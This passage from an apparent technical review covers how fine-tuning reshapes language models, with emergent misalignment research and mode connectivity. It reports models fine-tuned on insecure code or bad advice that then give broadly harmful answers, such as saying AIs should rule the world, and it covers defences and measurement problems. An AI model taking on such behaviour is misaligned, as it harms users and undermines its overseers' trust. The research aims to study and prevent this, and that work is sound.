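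When the loss curves more in some directions than in others, the gradient's direction inevitably drifts somewhat during training. For example, suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with an initial slope of 1 in both. Gradient descent with very small steps reduces the slopes to 0.05 and 0.74 by training time 3. The gradient starts halfway between the two directions and ends within four degrees of the second.

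Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko repeated the experiment with LoRA on GPT-2 and the smaller DistilGPT-2. The subspace spanned by the first ten of the 50 recovery steps contained 77% of the total movement, compared with about 15% for the starting task subspace. Training therefore follows a path with few dimensions, but most of that path can't be found from the gradients at the starting point.

When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko confined training of these models to the starting task subspace, accuracy rose by 5.2 points, almost as much as the 6.0 points from unrestricted training. They draw no conclusions from this test because it forces training onto an unnatural path. But the result complicates the case against fixed subspaces by showing that a fixed subspace can contain a good solution even if ordinary training would leave it.

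They also compared a weight change with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. They made a steering vector for Qwen2.5-0.5B by subtracting the model's average hidden state on false statements from its average on true ones. They then took a single gradient step on true-or-false statements and measured how the step shifted the hidden states.

The two vectors had a cosine of up to 0.58 in the later layers, about 17 times the value expected for random vectors of this size. Adding the shift from the gradient step to the original model improved its accuracy by up to ten points. The resemblance disappeared when the learning rate was ten times as high. The match is partial, since a cosine of 0.58 means that about a third of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The result also comes from only one model and one task.

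Gröger and colleagues apply a constant push while keeping the original weights fixed, whereas Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko follow subspaces that drift as the weights change, so the two findings are compatible. A direction that produces a behaviour in one version of a model may therefore work less well after further training. This matters for defences such as AsFT, which measures an alignment direction once and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning. Measuring the direction again during training would show whether it still controls safety.

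## Why does fine-tuning on one narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

A small update can bring out behaviour that none of the training examples contain. In early 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as unsafe. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should rule the world.

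Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had lower rates, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code.

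The fine-tuned GPT-4o still declined to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, so it had not simply stopped refusing.

Most later studies reuse eight of the original questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

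### How small can the update be?

The effect is awkward to study with insecure code, because only 67% of the resulting models' answers were coherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, raised this to 99% with new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. They found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion weights and produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

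A rank-1 adapter adds baᵀ to one weight matrix, where a and b are trained vectors. For a hidden state z, this adds (a·z)b to the matrix's output. The added vector always lies along b, and the input affects only its size and sign, so the adapter is closely related to the constant shifts that Gröger and colleagues trained. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers, but the weight change may still be large. When Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage*, they multiplied baᵀ by 256.

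Larger adapters can produce less misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 10.4% at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. A rank-1 adapter may have too little capacity to limit its effect to coding prompts. But extra capacity doesn't reliably keep the change narrow. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice still gave a misalignment rate of about 22%, though full fine-tuning on insecure code gave almost none.

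### Do separately fine-tuned models share a misalignment direction?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, trained rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To extract a misalignment direction, they averaged the model's hidden states over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. They then removed this direction while a model was running. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes:

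h′ = h − (h·v)v

A direction from one model also suppressed misalignment in models trained on other datasets and with higher-rank adapters. Six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, and two contributed only to misalignment in the training data's domain.

A shared direction would explain why the behaviour spreads, since the easiest way to make bad medical advice more likely may be to strengthen a direction that makes bad answers more likely everywhere. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that the behaviour spreads because a model represents many features as overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If two features have a cosine of 0.3, a push of length 1 along the first moves the hidden state 0.3 along the second.

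In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether blocking such features prevents misalignment. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many separate features, they found a few that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. Blocking features found with financial data cut broad misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains and reduced performance on the narrow tasks by only 4%. Misalignment returned under prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. The blocked features are therefore a common route to misalignment, but probably not the only one.

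Models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks do not always share a direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine of 0.77, but the insecure-code direction had a cosine of −0.04 with the medical one. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

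It is unsurprising that removing a nearly perpendicular direction didn't help, but harder to explain why it more than tripled the rate. Removing random directions for comparison would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

Part of the difference comes from the format of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code-completion tasks with the same content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the rewritten data had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original medical data. Across their datasets, changing the format lowered misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The convergent direction seems common to data written as advice or ordinary chat, but not to harmful data in general.

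### Is there a nearby solution that stays narrow?

A model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well otherwise would also fit the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise later work by Soligo and colleagues on why training doesn't produce such a model. The broad solution, in which the model also misbehaves outside medicine, needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model can hold back the broad change, but after a little more training without the penalty, misalignment spreads again. The narrow solution therefore seems to exist, but training tends to move away from it.

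In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. For every pair of runs, they checked whether the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. A much better score would suggest that this run had found a different and less harmful solution.

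With the usual eight questions, each in three formats for a total of 24, the largest gap in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points. The large gap was therefore mostly noise, and no schedule gave a meaningfully better alignment score at similar or lower loss.

This is good evidence that changing the schedule is a poor way to find a narrow solution, at least for this model and dataset, but it doesn't rule out a narrow solution nearby. Every run started from the same weights and followed gradients of the same loss on the same data, so the schedules mainly changed the size of the steps. Even 29 independent failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 10%, and these runs were far from independent. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the runs reached one misaligned minimum or several.

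Changing the training data works much better. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% harmless examples into the data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose examples that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and they left out refusals. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions ("broad") and to questions from the training domain ("narrow").

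| Harmful training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, with 5% harmless data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, with 5% harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 1.48% | 51.73% | 52.35% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 0.79% | 22.73% | 21.73% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.26% | 16.83% | 18.23% |
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.30% | 51.60% | 52.80% |

These models learned the narrow task just as well but showed almost none of the broad change in behaviour. They had the same starting model and training settings as the broadly misaligned models, so their weights are probably about as close to the original. Training on the harmful data alone did little to favour them over the broadly misaligned models.

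How narrow the effects of fine-tuning appear depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the coding data.

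*ContextLift* (2026) reports the same problem with advice data. Mixing in general harmless examples lowered misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but adding one sentence that hinted at the training domain raised it again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice. Mixing in harmless examples worked better when they also began with a sentence describing a situation. Harmless data may therefore reduce misbehaviour only in contexts similar to those it covers.

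### Can the original model predict where misalignment will spread?

If the effects of fine-tuning spread to prompts that the model already represents similarly to the training examples, the model's activations before fine-tuning should show which prompts are likely to be affected. Zhang and colleagues measured each test prompt's activations along 150 random directions to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. These predictions were far better than chance but explained only 22% to 52% of the variation across prompts.

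The average shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on training prompts, together with the 128 main directions in which those shifts varied, could reconstruct the shifts on test prompts with a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted in more similar ways. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity at a middle layer and 26% at the last layer, compared with 3% to 4% for random directions.

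The similarity of the shifts is weaker evidence than it looks. Gröger and colleagues found that even an untrained LoRA moves the hidden states for different inputs in similar directions, so some of the similarity would probably appear whatever the training data. The link with overlap is more informative because it concerns differences between prompts.

Li and colleagues used a simpler measure, the distance between a test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, and reported the best layer for each combination. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts could produce one this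 strong.

For the advice datasets, distance also correlated with how open-ended a prompt was. A request to translate a sentence leaves little room for a harmful answer, wherever it lies in activation space. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment appears more readily when prompts leave room for a harmful answer, and when training and test prompts have a similar structure.

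### How much depends on the measurement?

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data (interleaving) prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to the test questions. Lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Harmless data that fell inside a particular region of the models' activations was predictably more effective, though no single property of the data explained the conflicting results. Rewriting harmless examples to fall inside this region greatly reduced misalignment in both models. Interleaving can therefore reduce misalignment even though tests with short questions give an inaccurate measure of how much.

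The length of the training answers matters too. Rao and colleagues found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again.

Low misalignment rates need particular caution because fine-tuning on harmless data can produce them too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences and found misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, slightly above the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on insecure code. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on any of several ordinary, harmless datasets also made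 it count as misaligned under the standard test.

Measurement problems can't explain the larger effects. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on good medical advice produced no misaligned answers to general questions, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced them 19.75% of the time. The difference was much smaller for code, with rates of 1.34% for secure code and 4.01% for insecure code. The evidence for a real effect is therefore much stronger for bad advice than for insecure code, at least in small open models.

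Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets and separately measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions from the training domain. Models trained on good answers to the same training prompts showed almost no change.

Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misbehaviour on the eight usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. These results count against a single misalignment direction that training strengthens or weakens, because models with the same overall rate should then misbehave in similar ways. Some of the variation may come from differences between the models before fine-tuning.

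The explanations based on shared directions and on data are more compatible than the papers proposing them suggest. Fine-tuning probably strengthens features that the harmful answers have in common, while the data's content and format determine which features those are. How strongly these features affect a new prompt depends partly on how similar it is to the training prompts. Curvature may also help steer training towards the broad solution, as Springer and colleagues propose for harmless data.

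None of this explains why models respond so differently to the same data. On Domingues and colleagues' scale, the average increase in misaligned behaviour was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size doesn't account for the gap. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA adapters had less effect on Qwen3.8 because 48 of its 64 layers combine information across tokens with a different mechanism, which the adapters didn't change. Full fine-tuning on the same data would test whether the model is resistant or the adapters just didn't change the weights that matter.

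## Are separately fine-tuned versions of a model joined by paths of low loss?

The 29 runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* may have reached one misaligned minimum or several. Their scores can't show which, because two models can score alike and still lie in separate basins. A more direct test is to move through weight space from one model to the other and measure the loss along the way. If the loss stays low throughout, both models lie in one connected region of low loss.

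### Curved paths between independent networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for paths of low loss between pairs of image classifiers that started from different random weights. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But the error stayed almost constant along a path with a single bend between networks of the same kind.

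Such a path runs straight from the first network w₁ to a bend θ, and straight from there to the second network w₂. Training keeps both ends fixed and moves only the bend:

1. Pick a random position t between 0 and 1 on the path.
2. Compute the weights there. In the first half of the path, they are 2tθ + (1 − 2t)w₁.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at those weights, multiply it by 2t, and move the bend a small step against it.

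The factor 2t appears because moving the bend hardly shifts the points near w₁. In the second half of the path, w₂ replaces w₁ and 1 − t replaces t.

To see why a bend helps, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and a loss of (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. On the straight line between the modes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the loss rises to 1 at the centre. On a path that bends at (0, 1.19), it peaks at about 0.17. Real networks have millions of directions in which a path can bend, and many bends work. Two runs that trained a path between the same pair of VGG-16 networks placed the bend at points 29.6 apart, although both runs started it at the midpoint and the networks were only 50 apart.

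Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths in the same year. Their method, adapted from quantum chemistry, starts with the straight line and repeatedly adds and adjusts points along it. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks that solve physics equations. The loss has a high barrier on the straight line but stays flat along a curve around that barrier.

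### Straight paths and the loss barrier

Straight paths matter more in practice, because averaging the weights of two models gives the midpoint of the line between them. For models θ_A and θ_B with loss L, the usual definition of the loss barrier is:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. Some papers use a different baseline. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the higher of the two end losses. If the ends have losses of 1.0 and 1.4 and the midpoint has the highest loss, 1.5, the barrier is 0.3 by the formula above and 0.1 by Song and Zheng's.

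In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that a straight path of low loss can join networks that share the early part of their training. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different random orders. If they made the copies late enough, the loss barely rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights. Early training apparently determines which region of weight space a network will end up in, long before it determines the exact weights.

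### How reordered neurons hide a straight path

Networks with no shared training usually have high loss barriers between them, partly for the trivial reason that their neurons can be in different orders. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. A second network can do the same with its neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks gives each neuron an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. If we swap the second network's neurons before averaging, the averaged network computes the absolute value correctly.

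Real networks have too many orderings to try them all, so weight matching looks for the one that makes the second network's weights most similar to the first's. For a single layer, this is the same kind of problem as assigning workers to jobs, which standard algorithms solve exactly. The best ordering of one layer depends on the orderings of neighbouring layers, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the orderings stop changing.

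Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering would remove the barrier between almost any two networks trained on the same task. The evidence depends heavily on width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that Ainsworth and colleagues first confirmed the conjecture only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In *BUMP*'s own experiments with ResNet-20 image classifiers, barriers stayed large after matching at normal and double width. Another part of the barrier comes from averaging, which can distort the typical size of activations even after matching. Jordan and colleagues reduced this part by recalibrating the activations.

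### Matching transformers

In transformers, more kinds of weight change leave the model's function the same, and these can hide a low-loss path between two models. Every block reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. If we rotate the coordinates of this stream and rotate every block's weights to match, the model still computes the same function, provided that its normalisation layers depend only on the stream's length. There are infinitely many such rotations, and reordering neurons cannot undo them. We can also reorder the attention heads, or change the matrices inside each head in ways that cancel out.

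*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to find these transformations. The method starts from weight matching, then adjusts the reorderings and the rotation to lower the loss of a roughly equal mixture of the two models. The next table shows the resulting barriers for small vision transformers on two image datasets and for six-layer GPT-2 models trained on books.

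| Matching method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching without rotation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers became fully connected by paths of low loss, but the language models did not. A barrier of 0.41 raises perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about half, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

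Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to much larger models and transformed both models in a pair instead of just one. This makes good matches easier to find, although any match found this way could also be reached by transforming one model. For two versions of Pythia-6.9B, the barrier on Wikipedia text fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For two versions of OLMo-7B, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53, and the model halfway between them had a perplexity of 52, compared with about 11 for the two versions themselves. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between the Pythia and OLMo results, and the paper leaves the cause open.

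The low Pythia barrier probably makes the models look better connected than they are. Li and Shen trained the transformations on text from the same Wikipedia collection they used to measure the barrier. The transformations cannot change what the end models do, but they can make the models in between better at predicting Wikipedia text. A tenth of the way along the Pythia-6.9B line, perplexity drops from 13.2 to 9.7 before rising to 15.7 at the midpoint. Loss at the midpoint is 0.18 higher than at the ends, but 0.48 higher than at that low point.

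The loss of ability is larger on tests that were not used in the matching. On SciQ, a science quiz, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9% and the matched mixture 64.4%. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why fine-tuned versions of one model are the easy case

Two fine-tuned versions of one model start with the same neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning rarely changes a neuron enough for it to take over another's role. They need no matching. They are also much closer together than independent models, and Song and Zheng give a standard bound that shows why this helps:

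loss at the midpoint − average loss of the two ends ≤ (M/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

M is the largest curvature in the region. If M is 100 and the models are 0.1 apart, the loss at their midpoint is at most 0.125 above the average of their two losses. If they are 3 apart, the bound is about 112, which is too loose to be useful. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole line between the models runs along the sharpest direction, so real barriers can be far lower.

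*Task Vector Descent* (2026), which studies merging as a way to keep fine-tuning a model, adds that large models have many spare weights, which also makes straight low-loss paths more likely. It notes that neither reason guarantees one. A shared starting point may help little after very long training. For example, the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are a distance of 1,821 from those of the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the argument above doesn't guarantee that loss stays low along the line between them.

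### Evolution strategies and GRPO

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one with GRPO and one with evolution strategies, which combine many random perturbations into each update. They trained each version on four tasks in turn, with 200 training prompts per task. The tasks were Countdown, maths problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

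Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy when used to train on one task at a time. On Countdown, 100 steps of evolution strategies raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. Evolution strategies scored higher on maths (72.4% against 68.8%), and GRPO scored higher on chemistry (74.9% against 68.1%). On BoolQ they were less than a point apart.

The weights tell a different story. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the model 87 times as far as GRPO.

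| After training on | Length, evolution strategies | Length predicted for a random walk | Length, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 86.6 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 122.76 | 122.5 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 173.2 | 1.84 |

About 88% of the entries in the GRPO update were almost zero, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001.

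Hoy and colleagues nevertheless found no accuracy barrier on the straight line between the two models after any of the four tasks. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line, and the models in between often matched or beat both ends. Song and Zheng's bound cannot explain this, because even if no direction had a curvature above 1, it would allow a loss barrier of about 950 between models 87 apart.

Their explanation is that evolution strategies mostly take a random walk, because the noise left in each update builds up along directions that don't affect the score. After T steps of size α, with N copies per step and d weights in the model, the expected squared length is:

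‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, 30 copies and 4 billion weights, this gives a squared length of 7,500, or a length of 86.6. Each further task adds 100 steps, which gives the other predictions in the table. The fit is within about 4% when the exact number of weights is used, including for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. GRPO follows the gradient and picks up little of this drift, so the line between the two models consists almost entirely of drift. If the drift doesn't affect the score, removing it doesn't either.

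This accounts well for the lengths and the missing barrier, but less well for the angle between the updates. If both methods had made the same useful movement and evolution strategies had only added drift, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011, around a hundred times the measured value. Evolution strategies moved the model only about 0.009 along the GRPO direction, while GRPO moved it 1.00. Either the two methods improved the model in largely different ways, or only about 1% of the GRPO update's squared length was useful. Hoy and colleagues treat the small cosine as support for their theory, which predicts the cosine's rough scale but not this difference in movement along the GRPO direction.

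The drift also isn't harmless for everything. Over the four tasks, the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, while with GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. The directions that are flat for the trained tasks are apparently not quite flat for general knowledge. (On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies came out ahead, so the damage isn't uniform.)

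The evidence that there is no barrier is also fairly limited. Hoy and colleagues tested only five points on each line: the two models and three points between them. Neighbouring points were about 22 apart in weight space after the first task, and further apart later. Kiss and colleagues measured accuracy at 25 points between matched image classifiers and found small peaks. In networks 16 times the normal width, these peaks were about 0.2 percentage points high and roughly a tenth of the way from each end. Testing only at each quarter of the line would miss them, and could also miss a narrow dip. A deep, narrow dip seems unlikely if nearly all the movement is along flat directions, but checking for one would take little compute. Measuring the loss would also help, since accuracy can stay level while the probabilities behind the answers get worse.

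### Different optimizers and other kinds of model

The evolution strategies and GRPO runs started from the same model. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, instead looked for low-loss paths between GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch with two different optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon makes each update to a matrix roughly equally strong in all directions, so its trained matrices spread their magnitude over more directions.

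They combined the matching method of Theus and colleagues with a path that has a trainable bend. For models trained with the same optimizer, the loss barriers on five datasets were between 0.18 and 0.45 on the straight line and between 0.01 and 0.06 on the bent path. The bend therefore avoids much of the barrier that remains after matching. A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, with a loss of 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the intermediate points they report.

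A low-loss path may not exist if the network is very narrow. Zhang and colleagues constructed a network with two hidden neurons in which no path of zero loss joins the AdamW and Muon solutions. Its inputs come in pairs, a and −a, and every input requires a non-zero output. Each neuron can respond to only one input of a pair, so one must respond to a and the other to −a. To switch from a to −a, a neuron must pass through a point where it responds to neither. The other neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the network wrongly outputs zero for one of them. Any path between the two solutions reaches a loss of at least ½ somewhere. Zhang and colleagues also proved that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions that satisfy one optimizer's constraints form a connected set.

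*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) finds straight low-loss paths, after matching, between models that send each input through only some of their parts. Low-loss paths are harder to find for generative models. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, studied a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and a small model that pairs pictures with captions. They built each path in thousands of steps. At each step, they moved some layers slightly towards the target model, rescaled the weights to restore their original spread, and retrained the network until the loss was low again.

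The caption model's training loss never rose above 0.09 along the path, whereas it reached 6.69 with Draxler and colleagues' method. The diffusion model's training loss stayed at about 0.03, but its loss on unseen pictures reached 0.15 along the path, compared with about 0.04 at the end, so the path is low mainly for the training pictures. Constant retraining also makes a low-loss path easier to find but less informative, because the path can run far from the direct route.

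### What a path leaves open

A failed search for a low-loss path is weak evidence that none exists. Draxler and colleagues' method failed on both of these models, but another search succeeded on the same training loss. Only a proof, such as the one for the two-neuron network, can rule a path out. The two versions of *OLMo-7B* may well have a low-loss path between them that bends or that requires a better match.

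Finding a low-loss path between two models also proves only that they are connected. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) points out that two models can lie in the same connected set and still have only long, complicated paths between them. A path is also a single line through a space with billions of dimensions, so low loss along it doesn't show whether the loss stays low or rises steeply on either side.

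Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that low-loss paths tend to narrow away from their ends. Curvature rises even where the loss along the path is nearly flat. If the loss is ½ky², where y is the distance from the path and k is the curvature, and training noise keeps y² at 0.01 on average, then the average loss is 0.005 where k = 1 and 0.05 where k = 10. Training therefore tends to drift back towards the wider parts near the ends, even if the loss on the path itself is constant. This would explain why a model rarely moves from one end of a low-loss path to the other during training.

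Yao and colleagues saw that the loss surface was uneven even close to a mode. Near the end of the diffusion model's path, the weights of most layers pointed in almost the same direction as the target's. Moving the weights in a straight line from there to the target still raised the training loss to 0.038, above the earlier path's maximum of 0.034.

For fine-tuned language models, the contrast between a path and its surroundings is probably even greater. Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy at the points they tested along a line of length 87, but the line follows directions already known from training to be nearly flat. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by only 0.071. If Qwen3-4B has similarly harmful directions, a step of that size off the line could damage its safety, and measurements along the line would not detect the damage.

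## Do models joined by a low-loss path behave alike on new inputs?

Two models joined by a low-loss path can behave differently on new inputs, because low loss constrains their behaviour only on the data used to measure it. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁, x₂ and the correct output are all equal. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so a straight path of zero loss joins (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so if a new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

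The same thing can happen in a real network. If we add to one layer's weights a matrix that maps every hidden state the data produce to zero, the network's outputs on that data stay the same. But a new input may produce a hidden state that the matrix doesn't map to zero, so the output may change. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) point out in *Flat oceans* that far more weight changes can preserve a network's outputs on one dataset than on all possible inputs.

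### Text models that rely on different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found loss barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT and linked these barriers to behaviour on new inputs. They compared 100 copies fine-tuned for MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 100 for QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). Copies for the same task differed only in their random seed.

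In MNLI, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that relies on word overlap would answer yes to both. HANS tests for such shortcuts. In the part used here, the sentences in each pair share their words, but the right answer is always no.

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between each pair of copies, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them. Suppose the loss starts at 1.0, falls to 0.4, rises to 0.8 halfway, falls to 0.4 again and ends at 1.0. The usual barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises by that much between the two low points. They grouped copies with small gaps between them and found two clusters for each task.

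| Task and test | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, HANS word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary test | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, reordered words | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary test | Correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources | Correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI clusters are half a point apart on the ordinary test and 20 points apart on HANS. The 12 copies in the smaller cluster treat a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. The larger cluster scores higher but still not well, since guessing would score 50%. It does worse than the smaller cluster on another part of HANS, which detects models that accept any grammatical unit of the first sentence as true. For example, "The dog barked" does not follow from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". The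 two clusters seem to rely on different shortcuts.

The other tasks give weaker evidence. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one copy. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the reordered questions, and the ordinary test separates them more clearly, so they may differ mainly in overall quality. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer, had barriers of similar size on MNLI but no clear clusters.

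Reordered neurons probably don't explain the barriers, because a matching algorithm left the neurons in their original order. More training didn't remove the clusters. On QQP, copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but copies near the centre of the smaller cluster moved further into it.

### Image networks with a planted cue

To control which cues their networks used, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position revealed the object's class. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on plain pictures relied on the object.

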